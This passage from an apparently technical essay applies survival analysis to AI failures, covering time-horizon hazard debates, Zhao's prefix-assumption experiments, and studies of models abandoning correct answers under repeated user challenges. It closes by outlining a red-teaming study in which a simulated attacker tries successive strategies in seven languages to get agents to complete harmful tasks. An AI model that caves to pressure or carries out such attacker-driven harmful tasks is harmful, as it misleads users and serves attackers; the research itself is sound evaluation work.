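Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, illustrate it by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. If a study follows scientists from the publication of their discovery, the winners must have lived until the award, while their rivals could have died at any time. Following winners from the award and everyone else from publication does not solve the problem, because the winners still had to survive the wait.

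The usual remedy is to update the factor at each turn, so that a conversation counts as having a topic change only from its first change onward. In the invented data, the hazard is then 10% in both groups at every turn. Any finding that a summary of a whole conversation is protective needs this check, and so does Li and colleagues' finding that accumulated semantic drift, the distance in meaning between messages, went with a lower risk.

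Updating the factor doesn't remove all of the bias, because conversations that survive long enough to acquire it may be less likely to fail than the rest. The landmark method instead classifies conversations by what happened in the first three turns, then follows only those still running. This makes the groups clear, but if the factor affects survival during those three turns, the sorting described in the language example begins before follow-up starts.

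### Designs that remove the sorting

The simplest remedy is to run every test item many times, with and without the factor. If the fragile conversations in the language example come from particular prompts, researchers can identify those prompts from repeated runs, and comparing the languages within each prompt gives a ratio of 2 at every turn. Without grouping the prompts, researchers can still detect the mix by checking how often two runs of the same prompt agree. In language A, 60% of runs survive six turns, so if all prompts were alike, two runs of the same prompt would both survive 36% of the time, but in fact both survive 48% of the time. Zhao shows that, under a standard frailty model with independent runs, this extra agreement is enough to recover a hazard curve that cannot be determined from single runs.

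*Interpreting Hazard Ratios* (2017) applies similar reasoning to identical twins, using the assumption that they share their frailty to estimate how much frailty varies. AI researchers can create the equivalent of twins by running the same item repeatedly, as many times as their budget allows. But repeated runs reveal only the fragility that comes from the item. If a muddled reply at turn 2 makes the rest of one run fragile, the other runs don't share that weakness, and the more fragile runs of the same item still tend to fail first, leaving the sturdier ones.

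When researchers can't compare runs within each item directly, they can fit a frailty model, which adds an unmeasured multiplier for each item to Cox's model. But a changing effect can look like frailty in this model. Balan and Putter simulated a hazard ratio that faded from 5 toward 1, with no frailty. In data sets of 300 observations, a gamma frailty model wrongly detected frailty 12% of the time with two observations per group and 5% with ten. They recommend groups of about ten or more. In a real data set with at most two infection times for each of 38 dialysis patients, they could not tell whether the effect of sex changed over time or the patients differed in unmeasured ways.

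A third design introduces the factor at a randomly chosen turn. Suppose researchers take the conversations in language A that are still running at turn 6 and switch a random half of them to language B. Both halves contain the same 26% of fragile conversations, so the hazards are 11.7% and 5.9%, and the ratio is 2. Sorting starts again immediately and lowers the ratio to 1.7 by turn 7, so the first turn after the switch gives the cleanest comparison. The switch itself could also unsettle the model, so the other half needs an equally abrupt change that leaves the language the same.

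Randomizing makes the two halves comparable at a given turn, but it doesn't make turn 15 comparable with turn 1. If language B doubled the hazard only in fragile conversations, the ratio under this design would be 1.95 at turn 1 and 1.5 at turn 15. It would fall because fewer fragile conversations were left, even though no conversation had become less sensitive to language.

Researchers can keep the mix of conversations constant by restarting many runs from the same saved history. A chatbot's reply depends on the text it receives, so they can save a conversation at turn 15 and generate the next reply 200 times with the factor and 200 times without it. They can then cut the same conversation at turn 2 and repeat the comparison with the same final question. If they choose the conversations in advance and replace any failed reply with a correct one so that no conversation drops out, a difference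 between the early and late ratios can't come from selection.

The result applies only to the histories the researchers used, so they need many of them. A model may also react oddly to a transcript containing replies it would not have written. The design also measures only the factor's effect from the restart onward. If a persona has shaped fifteen turns of conversation, removing it from the instructions at turn 15 does not remove its effects on the history. To measure the persona's whole influence, researchers would have to build two histories from the first turn, one with the persona and one without, but these would then differ in many other ways.

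## Does the overall risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether AI agents become more or less likely to fail as they get further into a task, which is a question about the baseline hazard. If the hazard rises, late work needs closer checking, but if it falls, an agent that has worked for a long time without a mistake needs less checking than one that has just started.

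Most of the argument concerns data from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 170 tasks that take skilled professionals between a second and 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. They then calculated each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

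Unlike the sales data, these results show only whether an attempt succeeded, not the step at which it went wrong. They also measure time in minutes of human work instead of turns. METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own, and that agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard for every minute a human would need. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

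S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. An agent that has completed *T* minutes of work still has a 50% chance of getting through another *T*. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of half-hour tasks would complete 64% of one-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that the hazard is constant if each minute's worth of subtasks is equally likely to go wrong and one failure ruins the task.

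The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

The model fit humans less well. They completed about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human data combine people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern even if each person's hazard were constant. In a footnote, he warned that mixing easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

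In February 2026, however, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is below 1 when the hazard rate falls over time. According to Zhao's summary, the parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord changed his mind because it was significantly below 1 for every model.

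The table shows what these shapes would mean for an agent or a person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 0.04 seconds |

A lower shape parameter means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The curves differ most at high reliability, where there is too little data to choose between them. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as the one from METR's logistic curve. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more tasks than it has in total. In a later note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that Weibull curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as most versions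 of the logistic curve.

### One curve from many different tasks

Zhao's objection, published in November 2026, would apply even if METR had measured the curve perfectly. A curve of success against task length compares different tasks, and it can flatten because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length have a hazard of 0.2% per minute and the other half 5% per minute, and that neither hazard changes. An agent would complete 79% of 10-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 31% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks instead had the same constant hazard, chosen to match the 79%, the agent would complete 25% of one-hour tasks and 0.4% of four-hour tasks. The pooled success rate falls more slowly than this because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, but a researcher who saw only the pooled results could easily conclude that the hazard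 falls during a task.

This is the sorting described earlier, with tasks in place of conversations. Zhao shows that it can fully account for curves like METR's, which have the form:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. When β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly this curve, and the same is true of any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. Zhao simulated tasks with constant but differing hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.532, below Hamilton's range for leading models.

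If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is at most 1. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which meets that condition. METR later corrected a fitting mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow, and in Zhao's fits to the same set of tasks, β is above 1 for 15 of 32 models. Constant hazards can't explain curves that steep, and in Zhao's model, falling hazards can't either.

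The pooled curve could also come from tasks whose hazards rise. If a task's difficulty multiplies its hazard, and each task has its own Weibull curve with shape *k*, any *k* of at least β can produce the pooled curve. With β at 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (*k* = 0.8), constant (*k* = 1) or rising (*k* = 2).

Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of expert guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value, and thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are probably too high. Random errors flatten the curve, which makes the hazard appear to fall.

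The time a task takes humans may not be an even measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but does increase on either side of that range. It seems more likely that the tasks in that range differ in ways that human time doesn't capture than that the risk of failure changes as agents work. Reading the result as a survival curve would mean that agents almost stop failing after 2 minutes' worth of work and start again after 30.

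### What a second run adds

Repeated runs can reveal a mix of easy and hard tasks, just as they can reveal a mix of fragile and sturdy prompts. In Zhao's model, the chance of completing a task of difficulty *z* and length *t* is:

p = exp(−z(t/s)^k)

The scale *s* is the same for all tasks. If two runs are independent, both succeed with a chance of p². Squaring doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying the length of the task by 2^(1/k):

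p² = exp(−2z(t/s)^k) = exp(−z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

This holds at every level of difficulty, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. With a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. Completing the one-hour task twice is as hard as completing an 85-minute task once if *k* is 2, or a four-hour task once if *k* is 0.5.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8, two runs of the same one-hour task would both succeed 33% of the time if *k* is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. The more often the runs agree, the steeper the curves for individual tasks must be relative to the pooled curve.

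Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who separately analyzed METR's runs and measured how much the 50% horizon shrinks when all four attempts must succeed. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In the data, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6 in Zhao's model.

The method assumes that only the task links the runs. If runs launched at the same time share a technical fault, their outcomes match too often and the hazard seems to rise when it doesn't. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length.

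### The first hour of a four-hour task

Even with repeated runs, interpreting *k* as a change within a task requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be as a separate short task (the prefix assumption). METR's data don't include any task at two lengths, so reading the curve as survival over time means treating the first hour of a four-hour task as if it were a one-hour task. This may well be wrong, because a longer task often comes with longer instructions or more files, which could make even the first steps harder.

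Final results alone can't show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose that in one set of tasks, the risk is 1% per step through step 10 and 3% per step afterward. In another set, the risk stays constant within each task, but it is 1% per step in 10-step tasks and 2% per step in 20-step tasks. Both sets would have success rates of about 90% for 10-step tasks and 67% for 20-step tasks.

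| | Completed 10-step tasks | Completed 20-step tasks | Still correct at step 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rises within the task | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| Longer tasks are harder throughout | 90% | 67% | 82% |

Researchers who record only completed tasks would see no difference between the two. Zhao proves that whenever final results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no statistical method can tell from those results alone whether the assumption is true. Final results can contradict the assumption only in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. But researchers can see the difference by checking whether each run is still correct at step 10, as long as the first ten steps are the same in both versions.

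### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption in four preregistered experiments, fixing the design and the main analyses before seeing the results. The models received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, *a* and *b*, and had to calculate a chain of values:

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Every value was a whole number from 0 to 9, so Zhao could check each step. The 24-step task was the first 24 steps of the 48-step task, with the same numbers. Each experiment used 100 new instances, and the model attempted each one eight times at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

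In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The model did worse in the longer task on 65 of the 100 instances, better on 17 and equally well on 18. The gap appeared again in every later experiment.

| Experiment | Steps compared | Task lengths | Gap in success, percentage points | 95% interval |
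|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, second, same sampling settings | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, second, recommended settings | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, third, recommended settings | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1–48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, the extra failures came mostly after step 18. The gap between the shorter and longer tasks was zero after six steps and only 2 points after 18. Among runs that had made no mistake by then, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 of the shorter task, compared with 13.4% in the same steps of the longer one. The exact ratio is uncertain because the shorter task's rate was 5.4% in the third experiment.

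To find the cause, Zhao added two versions of the task that asked for only the first 24 values, one with lists of 24 coefficients and the other with lists of 48. Both included a sentence stating how many values to output. These versions split the total gap into three parts.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, points | gpt-oss-20b, points |
|---|---|---|
| Longer input lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More steps requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
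| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

(The parts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 31.6 because of rounding.) The longer lists account for the whole gap on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, so extra input can matter even when a model is far from the limit of its context window. The effect of requesting more steps is less certain, because that comparison also removes the added sentence.

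Longer lists could make it harder to find the right coefficient, but they also led Qwen3-8B to write 1.42 times as much, so the longer reasoning could be causing the errors instead. In many of its errors, the model appeared to have read a coefficient one or two places away from the correct one. Such errors made up 74 of 100 first errors in steps 19 to 24 of the longer task, but also 11 of 14 in the shorter task, so they don't show which explanation is right.

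Some of the gap on gpt-oss-20b came from runs without a readable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. There were 69 of these among the 800 longest runs. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the gap would still have been at least 22.8 points.

The experiments also test for a rising hazard using runs of only one length, which avoids the prefix assumption. If an instance's average hazard is no higher in the second half of a 48-step run than in the first, its chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, success over 48 steps averaged 49.5 percentage points below this minimum. For gpt-oss-20b over 96 steps, the shortfall was 13.2 points. The hazard was therefore higher in the second half than in the first for at least some instances.

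Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. This could be because the lists were shorter again. The restart also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the higher failure rate before it may have been partly due to self-conditioning, the effect of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones. To restart an agent this way, an operator would need a verified intermediate result.

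These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in real agent work. They cover two open models and one synthetic task, which the models completed in a single reply without tools. Real tasks that take people longer may or may not begin with longer or more demanding input.

Evidence on when errors begin in real agent runs is harder to interpret. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems and mark the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the median run, that fault came 18% of the way through. If the hazard were constant, the median would be that early only if about 98% of all runs failed, so at first sight the hazard seems to fall.

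But a hazard can't be calculated without the successful runs, and a mix of easy and hard tasks would also produce many early faults. A fault can also lengthen the run, which makes it appear earlier as a share of the total. Wang et al. describe an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

### METR's data again

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's data, which has two releases, one with the original 170 tasks and one with 228. The releases are not independent tests because 155 tasks appear in both. METR (2026) also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

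No model in either release showed a clearly falling hazard, since none had a 95% interval for *k* entirely below 1 in Zhao's main analyses. Among the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely above 1 for all five in the original release and nine of ten in the larger one. GPT-5's estimate in the larger release was about 2.2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8.

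The second set of results depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times in the larger release are values supplied by experts, because METR had no valid measurements for those tasks. When Zhao used only tasks with measured times, none of the ten intervals for the larger release excluded a constant hazard, but three of the five for the original release still did.

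Links between runs could also explain the apparent rise in hazard. To make this less likely, Zhao compared only runs launched in different batches. The hazard still appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models in the original release, but for only three of the five that had enough data in the larger release. Zhao's test for such links would miss most moderate ones.

If the prefix assumption fails in METR's tasks as it did in the experiments, *k* combines the change in hazard within a task with the effect of task length on difficulty. In a simple version of the model, the two effects add up. A value of 2 could then mean that the hazard rises within each task, or that it stays constant within a task (contributing 1) while longer tasks are harder from the start (contributing another 1). It is even compatible with a falling hazard if the effect of length is strong enough. The reanalysis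 therefore removes the evidence for a falling hazard but does not establish that the hazard is constant or rising.

A second paper, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached a similar conclusion. It is an anonymous submission to the machine learning conference ICLR 2027. According to Zhao, it used METR's repeated runs to estimate how much the tasks differ, without assuming a particular distribution, and obtained corrected Weibull shapes above 1. The paper acknowledges that data of this kind can't confirm its assumption that difficulty does not depend on length. Since both papers analyse the same runs, their agreement adds little evidence about agents in general.

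Zhao tried the anonymous paper's method on the Qwen3-8B results, where the correct steps are known. The method gave a shape of 7.45 using only final results from tasks of different lengths, and 4.20 using successive steps within the 48-step runs. The size of this gap is unreliable because the method tended to overestimate the shape in Zhao's synthetic checks, but a failure of the prefix assumption would produce a gap in this direction.

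Ord, Hamilton and METR do not appear to have replied by early December 2026, only days after Zhao's last experiment. METR's November update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks could help researchers choose between the Weibull and logistic curves, which differ most at the extremes. To find out what happens within a task, METR would also need to record whether runs are still correct at fixed checkpoints, ideally on some tasks that exist in both short and long versions.

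### A dispute about the baseline only

Ord, Hamilton and Zhao studied how each agent's success falls with task length. None included a risk factor such as topic, language or persona, so they did not test whether a factor's effect changes as a task goes on.

The choice of model is the closest thing to a risk factor in METR's data. Ord observed that as models improved, the Weibull scale changed a lot but the shape changed little. Taken at face value, this fits the proportional-hazards assumption, because that assumption holds between Weibull curves with the same shape.

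Relative to a person's hazard, though, an agent's appears to rise as a task goes on. If an agent with a shape of 0.6 and a person with a shape of 0.37 both had a 50% horizon of one hour, the agent's hazard would be about 0.6 times the person's after one minute and 2.6 times after eight hours. But all these shapes come from curves that pool easy and hard tasks, and the human curve also pools people of different abilities. The mix of tasks and people could therefore explain the change in the ratio, just as it could explain the apparent fall in the hazard.

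## Do topic, wording and language matter equally early and late?

Few studies of conversations test whether a risk factor's effect changes as the conversation goes on. The most direct attempt is *Time-to-Inconsistency*, in which a user challenges a model's correct answer up to eight times. Li and colleagues used 700 questions from 39 subjects, from elementary school to professional level, and analysed 36,951 turns from nine models.

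The eight kinds of challenge include a plain "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim to be an expert and an appeal to what most people think. Two of the eight suggest a specific wrong answer. For each conversation, the researchers recorded the model, the difficulty of the question, its subject (grouped into seven domains, such as law), the length of each prompt, and three measures of semantic drift.

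### Three measures of drift

To measure drift, software turns each user message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the messages have little in common. If eₜ is the embedding of the message at turn *t*, the three measures are:

Prompt-to-prompt drift: P(t) = 1 − cos(eₜ₋₁, eₜ)

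Context-to-prompt drift: C(t) = 1 − cos(average of e₁ to eₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Cumulative drift: D(t) = P(2) + P(3) + … + P(t)

Prompt-to-prompt drift measures abrupt change from one message to the next, and context-to-prompt drift measures a message's distance from everything the user has written so far. Cumulative drift is the sum of the prompt-to-prompt drifts. If three consecutive pairs of messages have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the prompt-to-prompt drifts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and the cumulative drift is 0.6.

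In the Cox models, abrupt drift was associated with a higher hazard for every language model shown, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to more than 4 for GPT-4o. Context-to-prompt drift was also associated with a higher hazard (ratios between 1.1 and 3.1), while cumulative drift was associated with a lower one (0.2 to 0.8).

These ratios are easy to misread because the measures overlap. Cumulative drift already contains the latest jump:

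D(t) = D(t−1) + P(t)

A new jump therefore raises both abrupt and cumulative drift, so its effect at that turn is the product of their hazard ratios. Suppose one unit of abrupt drift had a ratio of 4 and one unit of cumulative drift a ratio of 0.5. Leaving context-to-prompt drift aside, a jump of one unit would double the hazard at that turn (4 × 0.5 = 2) and halve the hazard at every later turn.

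Drift in this study also has little to do with changing the subject, because the user keeps arguing about the same question. Operators therefore can't use it to predict what happens when a user moves from tax advice to medication. The benchmark comes from *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares some authors with this study. Its example transcripts repeat the whole question after each challenge. If the later study kept that format, two consecutive messages differ mainly in the wording of the challenge, such as "Are you sure?" followed by an insult, and a longer question makes the measured drift smaller.

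### The tests for a changing effect

Li and colleagues ran Schoenfeld residual tests on two Cox models. In the first, each factor has the same effect across all nine language models. The second adds interactions that let the effect of drift differ between language models.

| Factor | p-value without interactions | p-value with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-prompt drift | 0.032 | 0.021 |
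| Context-to-prompt drift | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Cumulative drift | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Interactions between model and drift | not included | 0.003 |
| Length | 0.234 | 0.187 |
| Repetition | 0.421 | 0.356 |

This is modest evidence. With six tests in the right-hand column, a cautious threshold for each is a p-value below about 0.008, and only the interactions meet it. The two columns come from the same conversations, so their agreement is not a replication.

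The interactions are also the hardest result to use, because the single p-value of 0.003 covers 32 separate terms (the larger statistical model has 53 features and the smaller one 21). It suggests that how much language models differed in their sensitivity to drift (or to prompt length, which seems to be part of the same group) varied across turns, but it doesn't show which models or which turns.

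These p-values don't give the size or direction of a change, so abrupt drift could matter more at the first challenges or at the last. The change may well be small. If a factor split the conversations in half, with 1,000 failures in the early turns and 1,000 in the late ones, a p-value of 0.032 would correspond to a hazard ratio that changes by only about a fifth.

A changing mix of survivors could also produce this result, even if the effect of drift were constant. The simpler Cox model includes a frailty term for each conversation, but a conversation has only one first failure, so its frailty is very hard to separate from chance. A frailty term for each question would have been more informative, because nine models answered the same 700 questions, giving many questions close to the ten or so observations that Balan and Putter recommend.

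In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues inferred from the violation of the proportional hazards assumption that the risk of failure "accelerates as a conversation progresses". The residual tests can't support that conclusion, because it is about the baseline hazard and the tests concern the hazard ratio between conversations with more and less drift.

In *Firm or Fickle?*, at least one model's accuracy fell early and then levelled off, which doesn't look like acceleration. GPT-4o answered about 78% of the questions correctly at first, 75% after one challenge and 71% after two, then stayed between 70% and 72% through the eighth. Those are net figures, so new failures could have continued while other answers recovered.

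### What this shows about topic

The study covered seven domains and thousands of conversations, so it was well suited to testing whether the effect of topic changes over a conversation. Li and colleagues write that most subject and difficulty indicators pass the proportionality test, but their results table has no row for either. Readers therefore can't see which indicators failed or how close the p-values were to significance.

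Even a clear pass would be weak evidence that the effect stays constant in some domains. "Social sciences" combines psychology and sociology with moral scenarios and global facts, so an effect that grows in one subject could cancel one that shrinks in another. Smaller domains, such as law with three subjects, also have fewer late failures, so a change is easier to miss.

The feature counts suggest that topic did little to improve prediction. The simpler Cox model has 21 features, which matches four for drift and prompt length, eight for the nine language models, six for the seven domains and three for the four difficulty levels (a variable with several categories needs one fewer indicator than it has categories). The basic Weibull model has only 12 features, which matches the total for the first two groups. It still ranked conversations by how long they would last slightly better than the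 Cox model did, putting 87.4% of pairs in the right order compared with 86.1%.

If topic was absent from the Weibull model, a question's domain probably added little information beyond drift and the choice of model. But a factor with almost no effect on average could still raise the risk early and lower it late. The 39 topics are also school subjects of quiz questions, and they don't include the subjects that worry operators most, such as self-harm.

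### Was it the turn or the challenge?

To interpret any effect by turn, we need to know whether the challenges came in a fixed order. If the fourth challenge is always the emotional appeal, poor performance on the fourth turn could be due to the appeal or to the length of the conversation, and no statistical method can separate the two.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* does not state the order of the challenges. *Firm or Fickle?* describes two eight-round experiments. In the first, the user repeats one challenge in every round. In the second, the user makes eight different challenges in one conversation, and Li, Miao and colleagues write that they shuffled the order across trials. If the shuffling was thorough, each round would contain a similar mix of challenges, and accuracy would change smoothly from round to round. The table shows the published accuracy in percent for three of the six models.

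| Model and experiment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all eight challenges | 77 | 66 | 62 | 49 | 64 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one repeated | 64 | 63 | 56 | 48 | 60 | 58 | 62 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max, all eight challenges | 67 | 66 | 67 | 51 | 63 | 58 | 55 | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max, one repeated | 67 | 68 | 69 | 57 | 65 | 63 | 63 | 58 |
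| Llama 3.3 70B, all eight challenges | 54 | 52 | 48 | 47 | 51 | 23 | 24 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one repeated | 53 | 54 | 44 | 48 | 55 | 33 | 50 | 48 |

In the second experiment, Claude and Qwen drop at round 4 and recover at round 5, while Llama loses more than half of its remaining correct answers at round 6. Conversation length seems unlikely to explain these swings. Li, Miao and colleagues attribute them to the content of the messages, and report that Llama was especially sensitive to the claim of expertise, which is the sixth challenge in their list.

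The published numbers also appear to come from one trial rather than an average of several. All 40 accuracies for the five unmodified models in that table are whole multiples of 1/700, as they would be with a single conversation per question. An average over several trials would usually fall between those multiples.

In the first experiment, the user repeats the same message, so no round should stand out, but the same models dip at the same positions. The columns of that table may be the eight types of challenge, in the order that the second experiment used, rather than rounds. But an example transcript in the paper has a different order from the list, so the order varied in at least some conversations. The order remains uncertain, and anyone using this benchmark to study turns should first check it in the raw data.

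If *Time-to-Inconsistency* did use one fixed order, its main result would need to be reinterpreted. Cox's method compares conversations at the same turn, where every user would be making the same challenge. Drift could then differ only because of the question's text and the wrong answer that two of the challenges insert. A short question would produce more drift than a long one. If the effect of drift changes with the turn, the reason might just be that short questions are more vulnerable to insults than to claims of expertise.

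### A factor that lasts all eight rounds

*Firm or Fickle?* contains one useful comparison of early and late rounds, although its purpose was different. Li, Miao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three system messages, which are instructions that stay in place for the whole conversation. One described the user as friendly and possibly confused, another described the user as a sceptic who may try to provoke errors, and the third contained their default instructions.

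Accuracy was lower with the friendly description than with the default in every round. The gap was 8.1 percentage points after the first challenge and 6.0 after the eighth, and it ranged from 5.7 to 9.0 in between with no clear trend. The sceptical description made little difference, with accuracy averaging about 71%, the same as the default.

A single opening sentence about who the user is seems to have kept much of its influence for eight rounds. The comparison is too coarse to establish that the effect was constant, because with 700 questions each gap has a margin of error of roughly five points, and accuracy combines new failures with recoveries.

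The benchmark's consistency score barely reflects late failures. Li, Miao and colleagues give each round 0.45 times the weight of the one before, because they consider early reversals more harmful. The first three of eight rounds therefore account for 91% of the maximum score, and two models that behave very differently after the fifth challenge could receive nearly identical scores.

### Does cumulative drift protect?

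Li and colleagues call cumulative drift protective and suggest that a model that has survived several shifts may have adapted to them. But in the same paper, they describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as the high-risk group. That group had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while the low-risk group lasted 7.8 rounds or more.

Both findings could be correct. The hazard ratio for cumulative drift compares conversations with equal abrupt drift at that turn, but the group comparison doesn't adjust for abrupt drift. Conversations with high cumulative drift also tend to contain large jumps, which are associated with more failures.

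The groups may also be mislabeled. The published medians for the high-risk group range from 4.1 to 4.6 rounds, depending on the statistical model. If the groups were based directly on measured drift, and the medians on observed failures, the median would be the same for every model. The high-risk group may therefore consist of the conversations that each model predicted would fail soonest, regardless of their drift. That would remove the contradiction, but the grouping would then provide no evidence about cumulative drift.

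The protective effect could also come from the immortal time bias described earlier, because conversations that last longer accumulate more drift.

The Cox models avoid most of this bias because they update drift at every turn. But Li and colleagues base their main conclusions on the accelerated failure time models, which use a single set of values for each conversation to predict when it fails. If those values include the drift at the end of the conversation, the models use the outcome to predict itself.

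Some of the published accuracy figures fit that suspicion. The earlier version of the paper lists Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Statistical model | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, without interactions | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.446 |
| Weibull | 0.123 | 0.267 | 0.027 |
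| Log-normal | 0.122 | 0.265 | 0.000 |

The Weibull model also assumes proportional hazards, so its advantage can't come from dropping that assumption. A changing hazard ratio doesn't explain the Cox model's scores either. The Cox model lets the baseline hazard take any shape, so it should at least get the overall survival rate about right at each round, and predicting that rate for everyone never scores much worse than 0.25. A score of 0.446 more likely comes from how the researchers turned the Cox model into predictions.

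The log-normal score of 0.000 is just as odd, because it requires correct, near-certain predictions for every conversation. Either almost all conversations had the same recorded outcome by round 8, or the factors included information about how each one ended.

### A monitor for running conversations

A factor can help predict failure even if its effect is poorly understood. Li and colleagues turned a small accelerated failure time model into a monitor that estimates the risk of failure at each turn and raises an alert when it is high. In their test on 140 conversations, the monitor raised an alert in 76% of those that failed, often several turns in advance, and in 19% of those that did not. If about half of the conversations failed, each rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

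Such alerts are less useful when failure is rare. When half of all conversations fail, 80% of the alerts are correct. When 5% fail, which is closer to what an operator would hope for, only 17% are correct, and the rest interrupt conversations that would have gone well.

The length of a conversation also affects the chance of a false alert. A false-alert rate of 19% over eight turns is about 2.6% per turn. If that rate held and alerts were independent from turn to turn, 65% of safe conversations would have a false alert by turn 40. An operator would need a higher threshold for long conversations, or new weights for the later turns if the effect of drift does change. The test provides no basis for choosing either, because it used the same scripted challenges and ended at the eighth turn.

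### Hazard ratios for seven languages

The most detailed survival analysis of language effects concerns attacks on AI agents. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated attacker could get an agent to complete a harmful task. They used 176 versions of 44 harmful requests, with seven languages and three models, and made up to ten attempts at each. The attacker used a different plan, or "strategy", in each attempt. They measured time as the number of strategies tried and defined failure as the first strategy that succeeded.

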